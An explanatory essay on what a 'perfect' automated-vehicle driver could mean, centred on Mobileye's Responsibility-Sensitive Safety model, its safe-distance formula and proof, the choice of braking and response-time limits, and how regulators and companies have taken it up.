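# Specifying a perfect driver for automated vehicles

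## What a driving policy is, and what "perfect" could mean

An automated vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose computer system does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions. Features that steer or brake while a human stays in charge do not make a car an AV. The AVs most people have seen are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to an International Energy Agency count reported in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Waymo has passed 200 million driverless miles, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

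A human driver handles odd situations as they arise, but the builder of an AV has to decide many things in advance, such as how closely to follow, when to let someone without right of way go first, and whether to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry. If the builder could specify perfect driving exactly, the car could follow the specification and an inspector could check the car against it. Whether anyone can write such a specification depends partly on what it would govern and partly on what "perfect" means.

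### Sensing, planning and acting

Engineers commonly divide an AV's work into three stages. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, calls them sense, plan and act. Suppose a van ahead slows down with its indicator on. Sensing detects the van, its position and speed, and the flashing indicator. Planning works out what the van will probably do and picks a response, such as waiting behind it or pulling out to pass. Acting turns that choice into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The planning stage is the *driving policy*, the part of an AV that chooses what to do next, given what it perceives.

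Waymo's cars, for example, use lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to map the shape of their surroundings. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog, and a stored map adds information recorded earlier. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that one learned model fuses the sensor readings for quick reactions, while a slower one, which combines vision and language, interprets rare scenes. The slower model can prompt the car to turn round when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. Another component predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate layer then checks each path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

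Planning is harder to test than sensing. An engineer can test whether a car recognises vans by running its software on many labelled recordings. Recordings are much less useful for testing whether the car passes vans well, because a recorded van driver doesn't react to the manoeuvre as a real one would. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare this with the human driving test, which examiners hold on real roads for the same reason.

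Some companies now train a single "end-to-end" network that takes in camera images and puts out steering commands, with no clear border between sensing and planning. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that growing reliance on such systems introduces risks. He was talking about competitors, so his view calls for some caution, but it is harder to find out why a car did something when there is no separate plan to inspect. An end-to-end car still has a driving policy in the sense used here, because it acts on what it senses and people can still ask whether the action was right.

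### Policies, specifications and scores

A *specification* is a statement of required behaviour exact enough to decide whether a given drive meets it. A very small example is "At every moment *t*, the car's speed *v(t)* is no greater than the posted limit at that place." Everyone who checks a drive against this, using a record of the drive and a map of the limits, will get the same answer. "Drive at a sensible speed" is not a specification, because people can disagree about which speeds are sensible.

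A trained policy, by contrast, contains no list of rules that an inspector could read. Waymo's policy learns partly by reinforcement learning, in which the car drives in simulation and the training process adjusts the network according to the rewards or penalties the car receives. The result is a very large set of numbers that produces driving. One can hold the policy to a specification, as Waymo's checking layer does with physical limits and traffic law, but the specification has to come from outside the policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want their model of safe driving to be independent of how anyone builds the car, so that the same standard can apply to hand-written and learned planners.

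Test scores are different again. They summarise how a sample of drives turned out, and the trouble is that rare failures hide in samples. Let *p* be the chance of a fatal accident in an hour of driving, and suppose the car drives for 1/*p* hours. Its chance of getting through with no fatal accident is

(1 − *p*)^(1/*p*) ≥ e^(−2) ≈ 0.135,

and when *p* is small the true value is close to e^(−1), or about 37%. A car with a fatal flaw can therefore easily produce the same clean record as a car with none. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours, which at 30 miles an hour means 30 million miles of testing just to support a claim of parity. To support a claim that the car is a thousand times safer takes 30 billion. Waymo's 200 million miles exceed the smaller figure and fall short of the larger by a factor of 150. The authors add that any change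 to the planning software sends the count back to zero. That seems too strict, since a small change rarely makes all the old miles worthless, but it is hard to say how much they are still worth.

Other scores can also mislead. A low count of *disengagements*, occasions when a human safety driver had to take over, may only show that the test roads were easy. Simulation can supply billions of miles, but somebody has to show that the simulated people behave like real ones. A simulator might predict one policy's accident rate almost perfectly but fail on a new policy that, very rarely, does something so strange that human drivers panic, because the simulated drivers may not panic too. Waymo's simulator lets the surrounding traffic react to the car, which is an improvement on replaying recordings, but it could still miss reactions that nobody has yet observed.

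Waymo also uses a learned "Critic" to review drives and flag bad ones, on criteria ranging from compliance with traffic law to braking comfort. The company presents it as a guard against the car's "grading its own homework". However, the Critic and the policy it grades both derive from the same underlying model, so a blind spot in that model could appear in both. Even a critic that scores driving accurately does not define good driving, which requires the specification.

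### Component faults and bad decisions

Cars can go wrong because something in them breaks, such as when a brake sensor fails or a bug freezes the steering computer. Engineers call protection against such failures *functional safety*, and the car industry has a long-established standard for it, ISO 26262.

A car can also go wrong while every part works as intended. Suppose it sees an oncoming lorry and measures its speed correctly, but turns across the lorry's path because the car's policy accepts gaps that are too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the term *nominal safety* for whether a car decides well when its hardware and software are free of errors, and they note that a car with flawless functional safety could still crash into everything around it. By their account, no standard for such decisions existed in 2017. Regulators have since begun to fill the gap. GlobalAutoRegs, a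 site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists UN documents on automated driving that deal with performance in nominal, critical and failure situations. A specification of the perfect driver concerns decisions, so it can't prevent a brake sensor from failing, but it may well have to cover what the car should do afterwards.

### Right of way and the duty of care

Where two road users' paths cross, traffic law usually gives one of them the *right of way*, and the other must wait. A green light grants it, and so does a stop sign facing the other driver. But it can still be unsafe to go, because the other driver may not have seen the sign. The model proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues includes the rule that "right-of-way is given, not taken", which means that a road user with priority should not force a way through when the other fails to yield.

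Traffic codes cannot cover everything, and drivers also have a more general *duty of care*, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. This duty is part of tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation. It does not specify what counts as reasonable. That standard follows social norms, changes over time, and becomes clearer as courts decide cases about past accidents.

Reasonable care in driving depends largely on what the driver assumes about other people. A driver who prepared for the worst that anyone might do could never pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road, since that car might swerve at any moment, but one who assumed that everyone would behave perfectly would be dangerous. Human drivers assume something in between, usually without being able to say what. A machine needs these assumptions as numbers, such as how hard the car in front might brake.

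### Five things "perfect" could mean

Someone who asks for a perfect driver might be asking for any of these:

1. A car that never collides.
2. A car that never breaks a traffic rule.
3. A car that never causes a collision.
4. A car that drives at least as well as a careful human.
5. A car that minimises expected harm while still making the journey.

On most ordinary drives the five agree. It takes unusual cases to pull them apart.

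The first possible meaning of "perfect" is that the car never collides. A car can achieve this by luck, for example by running a red light at four in the morning when the junction happens to be empty. Careful driving also can't guarantee it, because other cars on a busy highway may hem the car in, and any of them may hit it. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government's consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, calls it unrealistic to expect zero collisions.

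The first of the consultation's ten draft principles, that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, is close to *never breaks a traffic rule*. A car can obey every rule and still be in a collision, for example if it stops correctly at a red light and a driver looking at a phone runs into the back of it. Perfect obedience can also be the wrong choice. If a child runs into the road and the only clear space lies across a solid line, most people would want the car to cross the line.

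The standard *never causes a collision* handles the case of the car at the red light, since the driver with the phone caused that crash, but it requires a definition of "cause". The usual rule of thumb is that whoever hits from behind is to blame, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a case where it fails. Two cars creep up a hill, the front one slows and rolls backward, and they collide. The rear car has hit the front car from behind, yet by common sense the car that rolled is to blame. Their mathematical model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is an attempt at a full definition. The standard may also be too lenient. Suppose a car enters a junction on green, detects another car running the red, and has time to brake but carries on. At least on a narrow reading, the red-light runner caused the crash, so the first car meets the standard even though a decent driver would have braked.

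That thought leads towards the standard regulators have mostly chosen, which is to drive *at least as well as a careful human*. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted global rules that require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The rules should enter into force in January 2027. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the level at "careful and competent" human drivers, which is already the legal benchmark for human driving. This is a higher bar than the average driver, since the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

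Besides the careful-and-competent standard, Britain's Law Commissions had floated "as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident" and "safer than the average human driver". When an earlier government consulted on the careful-and-competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that AVs could meet this one. The current draft describes the standard in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards. It sets no numerical target because, according to the government, Britain has too few AVs to yield meaningful statistics, safety varies between types of road, and collision figures arrive only after officials have had to decide whether to let a vehicle on the road.

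But even a careful human is limited by human reaction time. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, so close that an attentive person could not stop in time but a machine that reacts twice as fast could. If that machine instead reacts only as fast as the person would have and hits the child, it has done as well as a careful human, but hardly anyone would call that drive perfect.

A perfect driver could be defined as one that completes its journey with the least expected harm. The expected harm of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its severity, Σ *pᵢhᵢ*. The definition requires the car to complete the journey because a car that stays parked does very little harm. This standard can conflict with a rule that the car must never cause a collision. Suppose an oncoming driver drifts over the centre line. If the automated car holds its lane, there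 is a one-in-two chance of a crash that injures two people, so the expected number of injuries is 1. If it moves into the adjacent lane, there is a one-in-fifty chance that it injures a motorcyclist who has done nothing wrong, so the expected number is 0.02. Minimising expected harm therefore requires the car to change lanes, but the rule against causing a collision requires it to stay in its lane because it cannot accept even a small chance of hitting the motorcyclist.

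The sum also doesn't account for who gets hurt. Of the British draft principles, the sixth is closest to this definition. Under it, vehicles should seek to minimise risk and potential harm, but avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. The second condition is meant to prevent a car from lowering total harm while shifting more of what remains onto cyclists, for example.

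### Two situations to keep in view

Other road users often break the rules that an AV is obeying, by running stop signs, crossing against the light, or driving the wrong way down the road. Waymo (2026) illustrated its newest simulator with a scene in which the car evades a wrong-way driver; the scene follows a real event at first and then continues in generated images. The AV in such a scene has the right to its lane, but staying there may be the worst thing it can do. Traffic codes seldom specify how far, or how soon, an AV should depart from the rules because somebody else already has.

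In the other situation, an AV is travelling at the speed limit with a proper gap to the car in front. An aggressive driver in a pickup truck approaches fast from behind and shows no sign of slowing. If the AV speeds up, it breaks the limit and uses up its gap. If it changes lane, it may cut somebody off, or the pickup may swerve the same way. If it keeps its speed and lane, it breaks no rule and will not be to blame, but its passengers may end up in hospital. A careful human would probably move over if the next lane were clear. A car built to minimise harm might go over the limit for a few seconds, but to choose well it would need to estimate quickly how likely the pickup's driver is to brake.

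## Proving that a car never causes a collision

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action *absolutely safe* if no accident can follow it at any later time. They show that an AV's builder can't promise the car will never be in an accident, because sometimes no absolutely safe action exists. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway often has vehicles ahead of it, behind it and on both sides. If the driver on its left swerves towards it, the car can't brake without being hit from behind, and it can't move right because another vehicle is there.

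An AV will sooner or later get boxed in on any highway with more than two lanes, so a car that had to avoid this could not use those highways. Faster computers and better sensors would not solve the problem, since a boxed-in car that saw everything and reacted instantly would still have nowhere to go.

### From "never collides" to "never causes a collision"

Human drivers share the road by relying on assumptions about one another. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns those assumptions into numerical limits and defines what each road user must do once a situation becomes dangerous. A road user who fails to do this and then collides is responsible for the collision. The builder aims for the automated vehicle never to be responsible for a collision, and to compensate for other people's mistakes when it reasonably can.

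RSS starts from five rules that most driving instructors would recognise:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Nobody could check a drive against these rules as they stand, because people will disagree about what is reckless. Most of the 2017 paper defines such words in terms of measurable quantities. The definitions are meant to agree with human judgements of fault and also to permit normal driving. A rule that let the car change lanes only when no other driver would need to adjust would be careful, but it would keep the car from ever changing lanes in heavy traffic.

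They also want an engineer to be able to prove that a car complies. That is difficult if a harmless-looking action can lead much later to a crash that is the car's fault, because the engineer would have to trace every possible future of every action.

RSS defines the party responsible for a collision as whoever broke its rules, so a car that follows the rules "never causes a collision" by definition. We can't infer from this alone how many people get hurt. To mean more than that, the claim relies on a theorem that following the rules prevents certain collisions, and on the hope that the rules assign blame where a reasonable person would. A mathematical proof can establish the theorem but not whether the rules assign blame fairly.

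### The safe distance

The simplest case is a single lane with an AV following another car. Many emergency braking systems judge danger by the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) describes a car travelling at 10 m/s behind one travelling at 9.99 m/s. If the rear car's braking system acts when a collision is two seconds away, it will do nothing until the gap is down to 2 centimetres. This measure is based on both cars keeping their current speeds, but a sensible driver also considers what would happen if the car in front suddenly braked.

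The *safe distance* in RSS is the smallest gap that prevents a collision in the worst case that the limits allow. In that case, the lead car brakes as hard as the limits permit. The AV takes its full response time to react, and is unluckily accelerating all the while. It then brakes, but only as hard as it has committed to. Write

- *v* for the AV's speed and *u* for the lead car's speed,
- *ρ* for the AV's response time,
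- *a* for the AV's greatest acceleration during that time,
- *b* for the minimum braking that the AV commits to, and
- *B* for the hardest braking it expects of the lead car.

During the response time the AV covers *vρ* at its original speed, plus ½*aρ*² because it is accelerating. By the end it is travelling at *v* + *aρ*. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate travels its speed squared, divided by twice that rate, before it stops, so the AV needs a further (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*). The lead car also moves forward while it brakes, by *u*²/(2*B*), and the AV can use that stretch of road as well. The safe distance is therefore

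*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

or zero if this comes out negative, as it can when the lead car is much faster.

This calculation compares only where the two cars end up, so it doesn't by itself show that they can't touch before then. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, by Ichiro Hasuo (2022), a computer scientist at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, sets out the proof, which compares the two speeds from moment to moment. If *b* is smaller than *B*, the gap between the cars shrinks throughout, grows throughout, or grows and then shrinks. In each case it is smallest either at the start or when the AV stops, so checking those two moments covers the whole manoeuvre.

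Now suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, about 45 mph. For illustration, let the response time be 0.5 seconds, the acceleration limit 2 m/s², the AV's minimum braking 4 m/s² and the lead car's maximum braking 8 m/s². No regulator has set these values. They give

*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375,

or about 40.4 metres. The car covers that in almost exactly two seconds, which matches the "two-second rule" that Mobileye describes as a human driver's intuitive way of keeping a safe gap. The match is partly luck. At 30 m/s the same limits require 79.1 metres, or 2.6 seconds.

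If the lead car could stop instantly, the last term would be zero and the AV would need a gap of about 65.4 metres. The lead car's stopping distance reduces that gap by 25 metres, but the reduction is safe only if the lead car can't brake harder than 8 m/s².

### The proper response and the proof

In RSS, a situation is *dangerous* when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The car behind must then make the *proper response*. During its response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is standing still and the gap is unsafe, it must not set off. The lead car must not brake harder than *B*.

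Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds in this way never hits the car in front. They divide the journey into stretches and show that if one stretch begins with a safe gap, so does the next. We assume for now that nobody reverses.

1. The AV starts at rest. It may set off only if the gap is safe, so the first stretch begins safely.
2. If the gap then stays safe for ever, there is no collision, because the cars would have to pass through an unsafe gap before they could touch.
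3. If the gap does become unsafe, the AV begins its proper response at the first instant this happens. At that instant the gap is right at the limit, and the formula sets the limit so that the response will prevent contact however the lead car brakes, up to *B*.
4. The response ends with a safe gap or with the AV at rest. If the AV is at rest, it has to wait for a safe gap before it moves. Either way the next stretch begins safely, and the argument returns to step 2.

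As Hasuo explains, the rule reduces a question about future safety to a condition the car can check now, from the gap and both vehicles' speeds. The AV never has to predict what the lead driver will do.

With many vehicles nearby, the AV calculates a separate acceleration limit for each one and follows the strictest. This takes much less computation than considering every combination of neighbours. It works because the limits don't conflict, though they might if RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached from behind.

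So far the proof shows only that the AV won't hit the car in front, so another driver could still hit the AV. But if every driver follows the rule, there are no rear-end collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users, and conclude that no collisions can occur if all road users comply, a result they call "utopia".

The proof depends on the cars perceiving one another correctly, on their brakes delivering at least *b*, which is hard to achieve on ice, and on no lead car braking harder than *B*. Hasuo adds that a comet must not strike the lead car and stop it instantly. He thinks it unrealistic to expect RSS to bring about a world without accidents, because many human drivers won't follow the rules. The utopia result is better read as a test of the rules themselves, since they would be flawed if collisions could happen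 while everyone obeyed them.

A builder can apply the proof even to a car driven by a neural network that nobody can inspect. Hasuo describes a design in which a complex policy drives most of the time while a simple monitor checks the RSS condition. When the condition is about to fail, the monitor switches control to a basic controller that carries out the proper response, and it can switch back once the gap is safe. The proof then has to cover only the monitor and the basic controller, not the network. This protects the car only in the kinds of situations for which someone has written and proved a rule.

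### Moving sideways

RSS handles bends by measuring positions along and across the lane, as if the road were straight. Because roads can have more than one lane, it also requires a safe distance to the side. This distance must be large enough that if two neighbouring cars both accelerate towards each other for the response time, then brake sideways until neither is drifting, a small margin still separates them. The margin is needed partly because no car holds a perfectly straight line, and RSS should not treat every wobble as a manoeuvre.

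This example again uses values chosen only for illustration: a response time of 0.5 seconds, a sideways acceleration limit of 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and a margin of 10 centimetres. Two cars holding their lanes need about 16 centimetres between them. If one is drifting towards the other at half a metre per second, they need 63 centimetres.

Two cars can collide only if they are close both along the road and sideways, so under RSS a situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. Cars can therefore drive side by side, even though the gap between them along the road is zero. The rule also determines which car must respond. When one car follows another in the same lane, the sideways distance is already unsafe, so danger begins when the gap along the road becomes too short, and the car behind must brake. When two cars are side by side, danger begins when one drifts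 too close, and that car must stop drifting.

The same reasoning defines what "don't cut in recklessly" means. Suppose a driver moves across into the AV's lane a few metres ahead of it. The gap along the road was already too short before the driver moved, so the sideways movement made the situation dangerous, and RSS requires the driver to stop moving across. If the AV hit this car from behind, the AV would not be responsible under these definitions, although it would be at fault under the rule of thumb about rear-end crashes.

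### When another driver breaks the rules

An AV on a main road may drive normally through a junction as long as a car on the side road can still stop before entering it. Without this rule, the AV would have to slow down for every car approaching a stop sign.

Under RSS, having priority doesn't entitle a car to hit anyone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car stuck in a junction after its light has turned red. A second car, with a green light and enough room to stop, must brake for it. By the same rule, a car fails RSS if it has time to brake for a red-light runner but carries on.

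The fifth rule covers such cases more generally. Once another road user has failed to respond properly, the AV must look for an evasive manoeuvre. It assumes that the other car will keep accelerating or braking as it is now, and plans a path that avoids a collision and ends in a position that is no longer dangerous. The path can involve braking, steering or both, but it must comply with the AV's RSS duties to everyone else nearby. If the AV can find such a path, it must take it.

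Suppose a car on a side road approaches a stop sign at 10 m/s. With the limits used above for the safe distance, it needs 20.4 metres to stop. Once it is closer than that, its driver has half a second to start braking. The driver breaks a rule, and the AV's duty to evade begins, only when that half-second runs out. If the car has kept a steady speed, it is then about 15 metres from the junction and will reach it in a second and a half. The AV needs part of that time for its own response.

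A careful human who saw someone approaching a stop sign too fast would probably slow down sooner. RSS allows an AV to do the same but, on this reading, doesn't require it. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) opens with a driver who has the right of way at a clear junction but keeps a foot over the brake pedal, which is more caution than the definitions strictly require.

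RSS has a separate formula for a driver coming the wrong way down a lane. It adds the two cars' stopping distances and assumes the wrong-way driver will brake harder. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the AV brakes at 4 m/s² and the other car at 8 m/s², they need about 103 metres between them, a gap they would close in 2.6 seconds without braking. Once they are closer than that, the AV must brake to a full stop, even though it has the right to the lane. If the other driver keeps coming, the AV must also get out of the way if it can. If it can't and is hit, it is not to blame under RSS.

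The AV may break traffic rules to avoid a collision. In Mobileye's example, an object suddenly appears in the car's path, and the car must veer into the next lane if this won't cause another collision, even where the lane markings forbid it. The 2017 paper uses "legal" to describe an evasive manoeuvre that is consistent with RSS, not necessarily with the traffic code.

RSS doesn't weigh one possible crash against another. If moving over to avoid an oncoming driver would break the AV's duty to a motorcyclist in the next lane, RSS forbids the move, however likely it is to prevent a crash. People who think the innocent should never be put at risk for others' sake will agree with this rule, but those who want to minimize total injuries won't.

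### Pedestrians and hidden areas

RSS treats pedestrians much as it treats cars, but with different limits. Someone standing in a residential street might set off in any direction, so the model includes possible paths leading outwards from where they stand. With a response time of half a second, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the pedestrian could cover 50 centimetres before stopping. A car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them.

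For a person running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the reach at roughly 15 metres under the same limits. The ordinary stopping formula gives about 5 metres, so the paper may contain an error or an unstated assumption. The discrepancy makes little difference to the theory, but a car designed around the 15-metre figure would drive quite differently from one designed around 5 metres.

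Who has priority depends on the place. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must be ready to yield. Beside a faster road with a pavement, a driver may assume that people on the pavement won't suddenly run out. If a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red signal while a car approaches on green, the car may keep its speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must stop. If the pedestrian steps out later and the car hits them, RSS does not hold the car responsible.

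Hidden road users are harder to deal with, because a car can be in a dangerous situation that it can't detect. If it assumed that every hidden spot contained a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed, it could never pull out of a side road next to a tall building, since some imaginable vehicle would always be fast enough to hit it. RSS therefore limits the speed it assumes for hidden road users. The AV edges forward slowly enough to be safe from anyone below that limit, and anything faster counts as unreasonable. Once a road user comes into view, the normal rules apply.

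Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also rely on an assumption for a child behind a parked car, limiting how fast a hidden pedestrian may come out. This assumption is uncomfortable because children do run out from behind parked cars. With the limits used earlier, a car needs 20.4 metres to stop from 10 m/s (22 mph) and 7.3 metres from 5 m/s (11 mph). To be sure of stopping for a child who might appear 8 metres ahead, the car would have to pass every parked vehicle at little more than 11 mph. Mobileye accepts that the safest car would crawl down such a street, but says that it would block traffic and that no human drives so slowly. In its view, society balances safety and efficiency by deciding what risk is reasonable.

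Some crashes have no culprit under RSS. Suppose an AV follows another car at a safe distance. The car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle. The AV can't stop in time, and it can't swerve because there is a car beside it. The AV was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. That driver broke the rule but didn't hit anything. The RSS paper acknowledges that responsibility is unclear here, but it proves that such a crash can't happen if everyone complies, because the driver ahead would have braked in time for the stationary vehicle and the AV would have stopped in response.

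### Choosing the numbers

All these guarantees depend on the limits, and modest changes to the limits have large effects. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time in the example where both cars travel at 20 m/s.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time 0.3 s | 34.1 m |
| Response time 0.8 s | 50.0 m |
| Response time 1.5 s | 73.4 m |
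| AV's minimum braking 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Lead car's maximum braking 14.7 m/s² | 51.8 m |
| Lead car stops instantly | 65.4 m |

Published work uses different response times. Hasuo cites a calibration study that uses 0.3 seconds and otherwise the same limits as the example. *SafeCast* (2025), which builds RSS limits into a system for predicting how other vehicles will move, uses 0.8 seconds on highways. The required gap differs by 16 metres between the two.

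Most of the difficulty comes from the lead car's maximum braking, because the AV can't know what brakes or tyres that car has. According to *Vision Zero*, some emergency braking systems brake at 1.5 g, or 14.7 m/s². An AV that had assumed a maximum of 8 m/s² and kept exactly 40.4 metres behind such a car would be about 11 metres too close. If it then braked only at its committed 4 m/s², it would hit the car at around 21 mph. A real AV would brake harder than that and might well stop in time, but the proof would no longer guarantee it.

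Assuming that the car ahead can brake harder makes the proof hold in more cases, but it also makes the AV keep a longer gap. At the extreme, the AV treats every moving car ahead as if it were parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a gap of 45 metres at 30 m/s as too defensive for a normal highway, but the example limits require 79 metres at that speed, so anyone who shares their view has to choose other limits. If the AV commits to braking at 8 m/s² and assumes 10 m/s² for the car ahead, the gap falls to about 30 metres, or one second. That is much closer to how people drive, but the AV has to brake hard whenever the gap becomes unsafe, which endangers anyone following it closely.

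The 2017 paper argues that regulation should fix these values, since they determine what one road user may assume about another. The values could differ between robots and humans, and between dry roads and snow. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) wrote that he and his co-authors meant RSS to start a discussion among industry groups, car makers and regulators. The values can also be learned from data. *SafeCast*, for example, infers acceleration and braking limits from vehicles' recorded movements. Values learned this way are realistic, but where drivers habitually follow too closely, the car may learn to treat that as reasonable.

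A good reason not to let manufacturers choose the assumed maximum braking rate is that they benefit from setting it low. A lower maximum lets a company's cars follow more closely. It also shifts the blame for some crashes to the driver in front, because a driver who brakes harder than the assumed maximum has broken an RSS rule. A regulator would have less reason to set it low. China's ITS Industry Alliance has approved a standard that bases minimum safe distances and proper responses on RSS, and the engineers' body IEEE addresses the subject in its standard 2846.

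### Later versions and Mobileye's current position

*Vision Zero* adapts RSS to cars with human drivers. Sudden hard braking would startle the driver and might get the car hit from behind, so the car starts braking earlier and increases the force gradually. The paper also generalises the safe distance to any agreed pattern of braking, and the same inductive proof still works.

The paper's engineering estimate is that the system would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. For comparison, it cites a finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, based on crash data, that existing warning and emergency braking systems are associated with 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. By this point, the paper calls utopia "(almost)" possible, since sensors and brakes sometimes fail.

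Hasuo mentions an extension of RSS that lets a car swerve as well as brake, so it can safely follow at a shorter distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that run some of their driving functions on computers outside the vehicle.

Mobileye itself now asks for more than RSS. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) set two requirements. A self-driving system should go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and it should eliminate unreasonable risk, with the provider open about where it draws the line. They set the first requirement even though in 2017 they had called it naive to try to guarantee safety by accumulating miles. They still deny that statistics are enough, since people also judge human drivers by whether they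 avoid reckless behaviour. The second requirement keeps the idea behind RSS, but it seems to let the company draw the line as long as it discloses it, whereas in the 2017 paper they wanted regulation to set the numbers.

At the CES technology show in January 2025, Shashua presented RSS as the remedy for planning errors, one of four types of error that Mobileye's safety architecture addresses, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. An example of a planning error is misreading what another driver intends to do.

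In March 2026 the German certification body TÜV SÜD formally recommended Mobileye's safety management system after a year-long review, as Mobileye (2026) announced. The auditors found that the way the company organises responsibility for safety in development, testing and deployment conformed to the relevant EU regulation. The announcement doesn't mention RSS, and an audit of a company's processes is not evidence for or against the theorem or the numbers that go into it.

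## What a car can do about a driver who is about to hit it from behind

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gives the driver behind almost all the duty to prevent a rear-end crash. The driver in front only has to avoid reversing into anyone or braking harder than the assumed maximum. This follows the usual rule of thumb that the driver behind is at fault in a rear-end crash. It also makes practical sense, because a following driver can see the car in front and widen the gap by easing off, but the driver in front can only widen it by speeding up or leaving the lane.

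RSS could have required a little more of the AV, such as accelerating slightly when another vehicle comes up fast behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because the car ahead of the AV may be braking at the same moment, and the AV would then have to speed up and slow down at once.

The AV normally follows the strictest of the upper limits that its neighbours place on its acceleration. A duty to speed up would add a lower limit, and the AV could not satisfy both if it also had to brake at 4 m/s² for a car ahead. RSS already contains one lower limit, the ban on braking harder than the maximum, but this never causes a conflict because RSS never requires the AV to brake harder than that.

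If the limits could conflict, the AV could no longer check each neighbour separately. The proof that nobody collides would also need a new method, because the current one covers one pair of vehicles at a time.

### Whether the fifth rule brings the duty back

The fifth rule, that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, seems to require what the authors have just rejected. Under this rule, the AV must evade a vehicle that has failed to respond properly if, assuming that vehicle keeps its current acceleration, the AV can reach a safe distance without breaking its basic duties to anyone else.

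The formal definition doesn't limit the fifth rule to vehicles in front. Suppose an AV is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) on a clear road, with a pickup 10 metres behind at the same speed. Under the illustrative limits used earlier for the safe distance, the AV could accelerate at 2 m/s² for 3.3 seconds, reach about 60 mph, and have a safe gap behind it. Read literally, the rule requires the AV to do this or escape another way, such as by changing lane. The definition doesn't mention speed limits, so the rule could require the AV to break the speed limit to get away from a tailgater.

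The two parts of RSS are consistent when only one driver misbehaves. An escape counts only if the AV still meets its duty to brake for a car ahead, so that duty always takes priority. If the car ahead is braking and the AV can't change lanes, the fifth rule doesn't require the AV to speed up.

They fit less well when two drivers misbehave. Suppose the AV has a green light, another car runs the red, and the pickup is closing in from behind. The AV's basic duties don't require it to brake for the car running the red or to speed up for the pickup, so it may do either. The fifth rule can then require both, and its definition doesn't settle which takes priority, so it can bring back the contradiction that the basic duties were written to avoid.

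### Braking gently, and having the room to do it

The AV's own braking often decides whether a tailgater hits it. The following calculation comes from no published study, and its numbers are only illustrative. An AV and a tailgater are both travelling at 20 m/s, 10 metres apart. The AV starts to brake. The tailgater takes one second to react, then brakes at 7 m/s², and so needs

20 × 1 + 20²/(2 × 7) ≈ 48.6 metres

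to stop. The gap provides 10 of these metres, and the AV has to provide the other 38.6 by taking at least that long to stop. It must therefore brake at no more than 20²/(2 × 38.6), or about 5.2 m/s².

Braking at 8 m/s², the AV could stop in 25 metres, but the tailgater would hit it after 1.7 seconds, at a closing speed of nearly 9 m/s (about 20 mph). Under RSS, the AV may brake this hard and the tailgater is responsible for the collision. The fifth rule doesn't help much. Until the tailgater brakes, the AV has to assume he never will, so gentle braking doesn't count as a way to avoid the collision. By the time he brakes, an AV that began at 8 m/s² would have to ease off to about 1.7 m/s², which may be too gentle to meet its duty to the car ahead.

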